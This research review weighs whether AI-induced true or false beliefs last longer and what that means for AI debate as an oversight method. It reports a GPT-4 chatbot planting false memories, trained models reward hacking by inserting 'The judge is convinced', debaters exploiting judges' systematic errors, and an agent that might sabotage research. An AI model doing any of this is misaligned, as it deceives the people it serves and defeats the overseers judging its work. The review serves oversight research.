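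Fifty people answered these questions on an online form, and 50 answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. Another 50 talked with a chatbot built on GPT-4, which reacted to their answers. When they agreed with a false detail, it told them they were right and often explained why the detail mattered. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo. The 50 people in the control group skipped the questioning.

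Everyone then took a memory test, and 194 of them took it again a week later. The table shows how often people gave a false answer to the five critical questions. Leads over the control group are in percentage points.

| Group | Same day | A week later | Lead over control, same day | Lead over control, a week later | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | | | |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 | 8.8 | 0.81 |
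| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 | 16.4 | 0.64 |

Chan and colleagues point out that the number of false memories in the GPT-4 group stayed the same over the week. But the number in the control group almost doubled, so the difference the chatbot made shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4, a retention ratio of 0.64.

With about 50 people in each group, that ratio is very rough. The spread of the scores implies a confidence interval for the later difference of about 7 to 26 points, so the ratio could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The differences between the three ratios in the table could easily be due to chance.

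The control group also makes the result hard to interpret, as it did in the study of psychology myths. Its members were never asked the misleading questions, but the memory test itself asked whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. A week later, some of them may have remembered a tattoo but not that it came from the test. If the same thing happened in the GPT-4 group, some of the memories the chatbot planted must have faded, or the total would have risen. Alternatively, the most suggestible people in that group may have already accepted the false details on the first day, in which case the planted memories could have lasted in full while false memories became more common in the control group. The group totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but counting how many individual answers changed in each direction would help.

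The GPT-4 chatbot in the experiment also confirmed people's correct answers to the ordinary questions, but this made no detectable difference to how sure they were of their true memories. On a scale from 0 to 3, their confidence averaged 2.26 on the first day, compared with 2.28 in the control group. Without an initial effect on true memories, the experiment could not test whether such an effect fades more slowly than the effect on false ones.

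The false memories were of a robbery that participants had watched on video, and the chatbot produced them by working false details into its questions, not by arguing for them. Participants also thought they were helping a police chatbot with an interview, whereas a debate judge knows that both debaters are trying to win. The result is most relevant to a judge who remembers an invented detail from a debate but forgets which debater supplied it.

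A very crude estimate of the retention gap is 0.2 in favour of the truth, based on retention of 0.64 after a week for the false beliefs in Chan and colleagues' experiment and 0.84 after ten days for the true ones taught by Corbett and Tangen's tutor. Even if we treat both immediate effects as exact, sampling error in the later measurements allows a gap anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. Besides the truth of the claim, the experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the subject, the AI's method and how strongly people believed the claim beforehand.

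### Affirmed facts and corrected myths

In experiments without AI, psychologists have compared how long beliefs about true and false statements last. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017), participants rated their belief in 20 common myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. The statements were chosen so that people would be unsure about both kinds. Among the 93 students in the first experiment, average belief started at 6.0 for the myths and 5.7 for the facts.

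After rating each statement, students read whether it was true or false. Half of the explanations just gave the answer, and the other half added three or four sentences of reasons. For example, a brief explanation might say that playing Mozart to children does not raise their IQ, and a detailed one might add that the original study neither tested infants nor measured IQ. Some students then rated all the statements again immediately, others after half an hour, and others after a week.

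Belief in the facts rose and stayed up for the week. Belief in the myths fell but had partly recovered a week later. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked indirect questions, such as what percentage of lies detectives can catch by watching for physical signs. A second experiment with 109 people aged 50 to 87 gave very similar results over the first week. It also included a group that waited three weeks. Between the first week and the third, beliefs about facts and myths moved back toward their starting levels by similar amounts.

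Every belief change that Swire and colleagues tried to produce was towards the truth, so their results don't show that truths outlast falsehoods, even over a week. The difference they tested was between rejecting a false statement, such as that Mozart raises IQ, and accepting a surprising true one. Both leave a person with a true belief.

Swire and colleagues attribute the result to the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem true because they feel familiar. People may also recall details, such as a label that said "false", but this takes more effort and becomes less reliable with time. Familiarity and the details both support belief in a fact, but only the details count against a myth, so the myth starts to seem true again once people forget them.

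If this explanation also holds for conversations with AI, false beliefs could last longer than true ones. An AI that promotes a conspiracy theory asks people to accept a statement, while an AI that debunks the theory asks them to reject it. The new false belief should then last like an affirmed fact, and the correction should fade like the retraction of a myth. The retention gap would be negative, at least for the first week or so. However, this would be due to the correction's wording rather than its truth. A debunking AI could instead give people a true statement to remember, such as that Concorde was in commercial service, and familiarity would then help the correction last.

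The myths and facts also differed in ways that could explain part of the result. In a pilot study, people rated how sure they were that they had heard each statement before, and the myths averaged about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the facts. So the beliefs that rebounded were often old ones, which people may have kept hearing during the week. Belief in the affirmed facts also ended up closer to the top of the scale than belief in the myths did to the bottom, so some fading of the facts may not have shown.

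Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, used more closely matched statements. They wrote 48 pairs of headlines that were identical except for one detail. In one pair, the true version named California as the state that receives the most federal money, and the false version named Virginia. Participants rated a mixture of true and false headlines, saw labelled affirmations and corrections for most of them, and rated the headlines again. In one experiment, 351 people returned after a week, and in another, 369 returned after a month.

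Affirming a true headline raised its accuracy rating by more than a standard deviation. The rating then fell back towards its original level, more after a month than after a week. Corrected false headlines also regained some of their credibility. So affirming a fact doesn't reliably keep belief in it from fading, even for a week.

People who were certain, both immediately and later, that a headline had been corrected continued to disbelieve it. When they were certain at first but not later, their belief rose again, and after a month it was roughly back to its original level. The link between memory and belief is a correlation, so perhaps people forget corrections more easily when they find the headline believable. The corrections that lasted best showed the false detail followed by the true one, but people also spent twice as long looking at them.

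### What remains of a retracted claim

People often keep using false information even after they accept a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a story that contains a false detail, read a retraction, and then answer questions about what happened. According to Swire and colleagues, a simple retraction usually only halves the number of times people refer to the false detail. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them. Debunking works best when it includes a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong.

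Some psychologists worried that corrections could backfire, because they repeat the false claim, which makes it more familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* describes three experiments on people who first encountered a false claim through its correction. The first found weak signs of backfiring. The other two found substantial evidence against it, even when people were distracted while reading the correction and answered questions a week later. In Swire and colleagues' experiment with students, only one of the twenty myths had a higher average rating a week after its correction than before it, and the rise was small.

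These experiments all concern retracted claims. A claim that nobody retracts should keep at least as much influence, so this research makes it unlikely that the false conclusions people draw from an AI would vanish within days. The experiments don't show that false conclusions would last longer than true ones, because none of them included a retracted true claim for comparison.

Fact-checks don't provide a firm benchmark for how long true beliefs last either, since the studies that Jaidka and colleagues cite disagree about how long the effects of fact-checks last. Suppose researchers followed only people whom an AI had misled, and found that 40% of the change remained after a month. Shifts towards the truth have lasted both better and worse than that, so the researchers could infer little from this figure alone about the gap in retention between true and false beliefs.

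Most of these studies track what happens to belief in a false statement after a correction. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, which concerns claims about the Olympics, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how long the effect of confirming a true statement lasts over several weeks. It compares people's later ratings of confirmed statements with their own earlier ratings and with ratings of true statements they had not seen before. The second comparison checks whether people have simply become more willing to believe things.

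### What else separates true conclusions from false ones

Even a follow-up that covered both sides could be misleading, because true claims tend to have other features that may help a belief last. Many are plausible because they fit with what people already know, which may make them easier to remember or work out again. A plausible false claim has the same advantage over a true one that seems strange.

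Prior belief is another problem. Suppose that truth itself makes no difference to how long a belief lasts, but that people keep 70% of a shift towards the answer they already favoured and only 30% of a shift away from it. Suppose also that they favour the right answer to 80% of the questions in an experiment, and that every argument initially moves them by the same amount. The retention ratio for shifts towards the truth would be

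0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

and the ratio for shifts towards falsehoods would be

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The retention gap would be 0.24, even though truth had no effect on retention. If people instead favoured the wrong answer to 80% of the questions, the gap would be −0.24. The choice of questions alone can therefore determine whether true or false beliefs seem to last longer. The studies that correct conspiracy theories and myths are an extreme case, since every correction contradicts what people already believe.

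The size of the disagreement, as well as its direction, may affect how long a belief change lasts. Someone who moves from 50 to 60 on a belief scale stays close to their old view, while someone who moves from 90 to 50 gives up something they were nearly sure of. If an experiment argued for a falsehood to undecided people and for the truth to people who firmly believed otherwise, we couldn't separate the effect of truth from the effects of these differences.

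Later confirmation is harder to classify, because people can be more likely to see a claim confirmed if it is true. If true conclusions last longer for this reason, the retention gap is real. But an experiment has to measure later confirmation separately to show whether waiting would also help with obscure questions, where people are less likely to come across confirmation.

### An experiment that would isolate truth

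Researchers could separate these influences by using harmless, obscure facts and having an AI argue for the right answer to some people and the wrong answer to others. For example, they might ask whether Reno or Los Angeles is farther west. Reno is, because California's coast slants to the south-east, but many people would guess Los Angeles. An AI could make a good case for Los Angeles just by pointing out that it is on the Pacific and Reno is in Nevada.

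Participants would first say how confident they were in each answer. The computer would then randomly assign them an AI that argued for Reno, one that argued for Los Angeles, or a conversation about something else. This would produce four kinds of persuasion.

| Participant's prior belief | AI argues for Reno | AI argues for Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Reno | True conclusion, same direction as the prior belief | False conclusion, against the prior belief |
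| Probably Los Angeles | True conclusion, against the prior belief | False conclusion, same direction as the prior belief |

Everyone would rate the answers right after the conversation, a week later and a month later. If truth itself helps a belief last, true conclusions should have a higher retention ratio than false ones, whether the shift goes against people's prior beliefs or with them. If only prior belief matters, the ratio should depend on the direction of the shift but not on whether the conclusion is true.

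Researchers can't randomly assign prior beliefs, and people who guess Reno may just know more geography. Each participant should therefore discuss several questions, some where they lean toward the right answer and some where they lean toward the wrong one. It would also help to leave out answers that people are nearly certain of, because someone who starts at 95 can't move much higher.

Another advantage of the Reno question is that both answers are positive statements of the same form. Neither AI has to ask people to reject a claim, so the difference that Swire and colleagues found between accepting and rejecting claims wouldn't be confused with an effect of truth. The researchers could use a pilot study to match the questions for plausibility. To measure the effect of later confirmation, they could show a random half of the participants a map of the western United States during the month,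 as part of an apparently unrelated survey. At the end, they would ask everyone whether they had looked up the answers.

Researchers should not tell participants any of the right answers before the last survey. A correction would end the measurement for that question and might also affect answers to other questions. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes earlier work in which labelling some headlines as false made unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

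This requires a delayed debriefing, which has a precedent. In the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, the control group saw false captions on genuine photographs and received no correction until after the follow-up, roughly a week later. The researchers waited so that the second survey would measure what people had retained, and their ethics board reviewed the plan. Some of those captions were about politics, and the American part of the study ran in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election. A mistake about Reno's location is less likely to hurt anyone, but an AI would be arguing for it, and it would go uncorrected for a month instead of a week.

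To reduce the remaining risk, the consent form could warn people that some of the information might be inaccurate, as Costello and colleagues' form did. The researchers should also send the corrections to everyone who took part, because a debriefing at the end of the final survey would miss those who had dropped out. Wahlheim and colleagues' results suggest that each correction should state the false answer and then the true one.

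The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that every conversation initially moves people by 12 points, and that a month later they retain half of the shifts towards the truth and 30% of the shifts towards falsehoods. The remaining shifts would be 6 and 3.6 points, a difference of 2.4 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 13,600 ratings at follow-up, half of them from control conversations, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person answers ten questions, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, and their answers to different questions are mostly unrelated, that is roughly 1,400 returning participants. Chan and colleagues' comparison between the GPT-4 chatbot and the control group had 98.

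## How well do people judge AI debates?

People usually answer a question more accurately after reading an AI debate about it, and a debate misleads them less often than a single AI advocate does. In the two most recent experiments that compared debate with a single advocate (called consultancy), judges still got 30% and 42% of the answers wrong after a debate. They answered right after reading the arguments, and no published experiment appears to have asked its judges again days or weeks later.

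### Early failures and hidden texts

The first tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each of two answers to a question about a long text, usually a science fiction story, and to pick out supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look through the text and choose. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments added nothing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose correctly 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

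Results improved when researchers hid the story from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were equally accurate under both schemes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. Human judges in that study were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. People who can read the story score about 89% on questions of this kind.

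Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making AI systems more persuasive, this time with an AI judge. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but it made the judge less accurate with consultants.

These gains may not carry over to questions without a hidden text. A judge who hasn't read the story needs quotations, and two opposing debaters will quote evidence that a lone consultant would leave out. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from debaters finding this evidence, not from judges checking the arguments better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks with no hidden text, on which AI judges who read a debate did not consistently beat those who answered directly.

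### Debates about COVID-19

People who judge debates about science fiction stories have no reason to prefer one answer. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 who accepted the mainstream science and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

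The judges assessed claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." They first marked a claim true or false and gave their confidence. Then, over three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides or one copy argued an assigned side. The copies could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could ask questions after each round and gave a second verdict at the end. A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

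| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups by about 7 percentage points. Consultancy seemed to hurt the mainstream judges and help the sceptics, but the study was too small to establish this difference.

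Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

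The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful, which could account for some of the 10-point difference in final accuracy. The improvement from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on that comparison, since it is measured on the same people before and after the debates. But no control group answered twice without reading a debate, so part of the improvement could come from a second try.

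### Judges who start out right or wrong

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by showing each judge only one debate or consultancy. Their 2026 study, which includes the question about supersonic flight, analysed 507 human decisions in five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and black hole imaging. In each experiment, roughly half of the judges started with the right general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, and the rest started with the wrong one. The study could therefore measure how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

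In the main result, 92 judges answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below half because the researchers wrote the false answers to fit the wrong general belief, which made them attractive to people who held it. Among those people, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate. Among judges with the right general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%.

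The accuracy of the 80 judges in the consultancy experiment went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within sampling error, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate judges' confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The comparison is again imperfect, because the consultancy judges earned less (an average of £11.48 an hour, against £16.93) and may have made less effort.

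With only 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%. Participants in two of the other experiments also read a debate and gave a new verdict, before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, which included 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points, with an interval from about 5 to 16, is smaller than the headline figure but better supported.

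The discussions that followed made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate. Combining independent verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three judges who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and to 65% when votes were weighted by confidence.

### What the opponent adds

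Both studies suggest that debate helps mainly by preventing new mistakes. The table separates judges by whether they started with the right or wrong answer. The percentages are calculated from the published results. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues cover all 324 judges.

| Study | Scheme | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
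| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Judges who started with the right answer were much less likely to abandon it after a debate than after a consultancy, but those who started with the wrong answer were no more likely to correct it.

The effect of the opponent is clearer in the COVID-19 consultancies where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. In these, 75% of the judges who were initially wrong switched answers, as did 51% of those who were initially right. In a debate, judges hear the same kind of challenge but also hear someone defend their first answer, and the figures fall to 45% and 15%. The defence reduced the success rate of correct challenges by about two fifths and that of incorrect challenges by about seven tenths.

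We should expect this if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An opponent weakens both sides' arguments, but the false ones more. However, the debate judges were the 51 people picked for their thoughtful engagement, and careful people may resist false arguments better whether or not they hear a rebuttal. An experiment that randomly assigned judges to the two schemes could separate these explanations.

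Debaters can also win votes with slanted rhetoric. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether that side was right or wrong (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

Consultancy is also easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. In practice, an AI system might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who accepted all its answers would be just as accurate. To improve on that, a debate would have to expose the system's mistakes without persuading the judge to reject too many correct answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, found it difficult to help judges who could see the output of an AI system that was usually right.

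### AI judges and training

The evidence on whether AI models could replace human judges is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates about as accurately as people did, at 70%. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when the researchers told it to answer as someone with the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, and the debaters knew this description.

Debate had very different effects on the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could teach them little and could lead them to abandon some correct answers.

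Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems, with one AI system proposing a solution and another agreeing or disagreeing with it. Debate made the AI judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

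These experiments show how accurate verdicts are when the debaters aren't learning from them. During training, an AI system can learn which mistakes its judge tends to make and exploit them to earn a higher reward without doing the task better. This is called reward hacking. To test whether debate reduces it, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic attacking its solutions.

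Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. With the critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy for much longer. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded by checking its answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because developers can't see when accuracy has peaked on tasks without an answer key, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

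Critics can also learn to exploit the judge. In early trials, their critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for a careful explanation. Their results are good evidence that debate can make training on a weak judge's verdicts more reliable, but they don't show how human judges would fare against debaters trained to win their votes.

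### Nobody has asked the judges again

None of the experiments with human judges appears to have collected verdicts after a delay. In their first study, Parrish and colleagues told judges immediately after each answer whether they were right, and Michael and colleagues did the same after each debate. The studies by Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues report verdicts from the session and describe no later survey. How long beliefs produced by a debate last, whether right or wrong, has therefore not been measured.

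Follow-up studies of one-sided AI persuasion can't be used to infer how long debate judges' changes of mind last, because judges hear the rebuttal along with the claim. Someone persuaded by a lone chatbot may hear the best objections only later, from friends or in the news, and change back. A debate judge has already weighed those objections, so hearing them again may have less effect. On that reasoning, changes of mind after a debate should last longer. But the judge has also heard an argument for the losing answer. If they forget why that answer lost, they may return to it sooner than someone who never heard the argument.

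Much of the benefit of debate also comes from keeping people from abandoning correct beliefs. If 100 judges started with the right answer, then at the rates in the COVID-19 study, a lone AI arguing for the wrong answer would mislead 51 of them, but only 15 would end up wrong after a debate. A retention ratio doesn't cover the 36 judges protected by the rebuttal, because their beliefs didn't change. A month later, their answers may depend on whether they remember the rebuttal as well as the false argument. Research on the sleeper effect suggests that the effect of a persuasive message can sometimes outlast that of a good reason to reject it, but no follow-up of AI persuasion has tested people who heard a false argument and its rebuttal together.

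Comparing how long true and false conclusions last is also harder after a debate. In a one-sided experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read the case for the truth or the case for the falsehood. In a debate, every judge reads both cases and decides which to believe. Judges who choose the wrong answer may know less about the subject or have read less carefully. If their conclusions fade faster, these differences could be the reason, rather than the conclusions being false.

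## Where does it matter for oversight whether a judge's belief lasts?

How long a judge keeps believing a debate's outcome matters most when the same person judges many related debates, because they carry each conclusion into the next one. It also matters when an organisation acts on a verdict weeks later. When a verdict is used only to train a model, the judge's later change of mind comes too late to affect the training.

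### Verdicts that train a model

Suppose a debate judge wrongly decides that the United States never banned supersonic passenger flights. Within minutes, the training program adjusts the model to argue more like the winner and moves on to the next question. If the judge reads about Concorde a week later and changes their mind, the model keeps that adjustment. To undo it, someone would have to ask the judge again, change the stored verdict and retrain the model.

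The mistake can also last longer than the judge's belief. If a model that replaces human judges is trained on verdicts that rested on a false belief, it will keep giving similar verdicts after the judges have forgotten the debates.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely on simulated judges of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. It makes four claims:

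1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The second claim fails if human judges, or the model that imitates them, make large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to secure, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

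To support the third claim, they propose to keep scoring the agent's work by debate and retrain the agent at regular intervals. The potential harm from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between retrainings, has to be small compared with what is at stake. But this works only if the training rewards the right things. If the judges hold a lasting false belief, each retraining will reward the same mistake, however short the interval.

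### Verdicts that support a later decision

Suppose a company asks a panel to read a debate about whether a new system is safe to release, and the panel votes a month later. If the debate's effect fades in that time, some members would return to their earlier views. That would help if a debater had wrongly persuaded them that the system is safe, but it would make them less likely to block the release if a debater had rightly persuaded them that it is dangerous. The delay improves the decision only if false beliefs fade faster than true ones, which nobody has measured.

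After the vote, the members' beliefs also affect the chance of reversing it. Members who still find the case for release convincing have little reason to reconsider the decision. Those whose belief has faded may be more open to new evidence, but the system stays in use until somebody raises the question.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how such a decision could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. AI safety research includes many tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Undetected errors in this research could add up to a convincing but mistaken safety assessment, and the developer might then unknowingly release a dangerous system.

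A forum post with the same title, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten verdicts in a system's favour are worth little more than one as reasons to approve it if a single judge gave them all after accepting the same false premise.

### A simple model of carry-over

Carro and colleagues found that judges who start with the right general belief about a subject are much more accurate after a debate than those who start with the wrong one. An earlier debate could give a judge either kind of belief.

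Suppose that each debate pushes a judge's belief in a claim 10 points in the same direction, and that a share *r* of whatever has built up survives until the next debate. Before the second debate, 10*r* points are left. Before the third, the judge has 10*r* points from the second debate and 10*r*² from the first. After many debates, the residue before each new one approaches

10*r* + 10*r*² + 10*r*³ + … = 10*r* / (1 − *r*)

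| Share surviving until the next debate | Before 2nd debate | Before 3rd | Before 6th | After many debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 26.9 | 40.0 |

The value 0.36 is one of the one-month results for political opinions, so that row could describe a judge who reads one debate a month. The value 0.8 is close to the ten-day result for psychology myths, so that row suits someone who judges every week or two. After many debates, this more frequent judge would start a question at 90 instead of 50. A debater on the other side would have to move the judge 40 points to make them undecided.

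The model fails when *r* is very high. At 0.95 it predicts a residue of 190 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The pushes would shrink as the judge approached certainty.

The model may underestimate how much belief change remains when debates are far apart, because it assumes that beliefs fade at a constant rate. The follow-ups of political opinion suggest that fading slows down. If 14% of each 10-point push remained after ten months, a judge who had read one debate a month for ten months would retain at least 1.4 points from each, or at least 14 points in total, whereas the model gives 5.6. But the 14% figure is imprecise and comes from opinions about policy.

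Debates on related questions won't all push a judge's belief in the same direction. If each debate is equally likely to push it up or down, the residue averages zero across judges, but individual judges' beliefs are still shifted. The standard deviation of the residue is about 4 points when *r* is 0.36 and 13 points when it is 0.8. If the debates cover different topics, only part of each push is relevant to the next question. If a tenth is relevant, the residue that affects that question falls from 40 points to 4.

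Carry-over can be useful, since a judge who remembers true conclusions starts the next debate better informed. But if false conclusions last longer than true ones, carry-over can mislead the judge even when most debates push towards the truth. Suppose that 60% of debates push the judge 10 points towards the truth and 40% push them 10 points away from it. If 40% of every push survives until the next debate, the judge's average lean over many debates settles at 1.3 points towards the truth. If 60% of each true push and 20% of each false one survive, it settles at 8 points towards the truth. If those two shares are swapped, it settles at 4.5 points towards falsehood.

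### Evidence on carry-over

No published experiment appears to have measured how one debate affects a judge's verdict in a later one. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate, so their study avoided any such effect. The COVID-19 study may offer a way to look for it, because its debate judges averaged nearly nine sessions each. Comparing each judge's early and late verdicts would be a start, although practice would also change them.

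Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate about one question helps judges answer another on the same subject. For example, some judges read the debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic planes carried passengers should have found the accident question easier.

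Judges' accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions before the debate and 58.4% on the related questions after it. The second figure isn't clearly better than guessing (confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues think the benefit does transfer, because judges who answered the question they had just read about did no better, at 57.6%. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so there could be substantial transfer or none. The related questions may also have been easier than the original ones. Because the judges answered immediately, the test measures how far a conclusion spreads to related questions but can't show how long it lasts.

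Judges can also carry over their trust in whoever is arguing from one question to the next. In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had five short conversations with the same adviser, each about a different question. In the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the adviser won people over in the fifth conversation, when it always disagreed with them.

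| Experiment | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI adviser | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, AI adviser | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

The best test of feedback is Experiment 3, which assigned it at random. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. People who knew the adviser had been wrong four times in a row followed it 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had received no feedback. Without feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record 10 percentage points less often than one that had always been wrong, but this difference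 could be due to chance.

In Experiment 2, people without feedback rated the consistently wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't act on that impression. Trust seems to start high and fall only when people see evidence of errors. In Experiment 1, the consistently wrong adviser won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, whereas success rates in Experiment 2 showed no systematic change.

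All five conversations took place in one session, so these results don't show how long distrust lasts. Debate also differs from advice because one of the two debaters is usually wrong. If both are copies of the same model, a judge may be unable to tell which one was honest in an earlier debate. The judge could still come to trust a style of argument, and without feedback they might never find out that it was misleading them.

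### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

Imagine a judge who is right about 70 questions out of 100. If the errors are random, an honest debater has a 70% chance of winning on every question, so honesty is always the better strategy and training pushes the model towards it. Now suppose the judge is still right about 70 questions, but gets the same 30 wrong every time because they all involve a false premise that the judge accepted in an earlier debate. A dishonest debater always wins on those questions, so training will teach the model to lie about them.

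Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases or emotions. The effect of slanted rhetoric that Liu and colleagues measured is one example.

Reward hacking exploits such errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, it learned to impersonate others and to insert comments such as "The judge is convinced". They also tested a judge too weak to solve the problems alone. When the solver could answer the critic, accuracy under this judge rose nearly to the level the standard judge reached with a single criticism. An extra turn can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, but it lengthens every debate.

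Trained debaters may also steer towards the questions on which a judge is unreliable. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a judge might be wrong on very few of the questions people normally ask, yet face mostly those few once the debaters have learned which ones they are. Asking more questions of the same kind reduces random noise but doesn't help with this problem.

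The post proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of questions. A claim then wins only if its argument would survive that many mistakes, wherever they fall. One reader asked how to set the share without an answer key. The suggestions in reply were to pay larger and more expert teams to check a sample, or to raise the share until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little.

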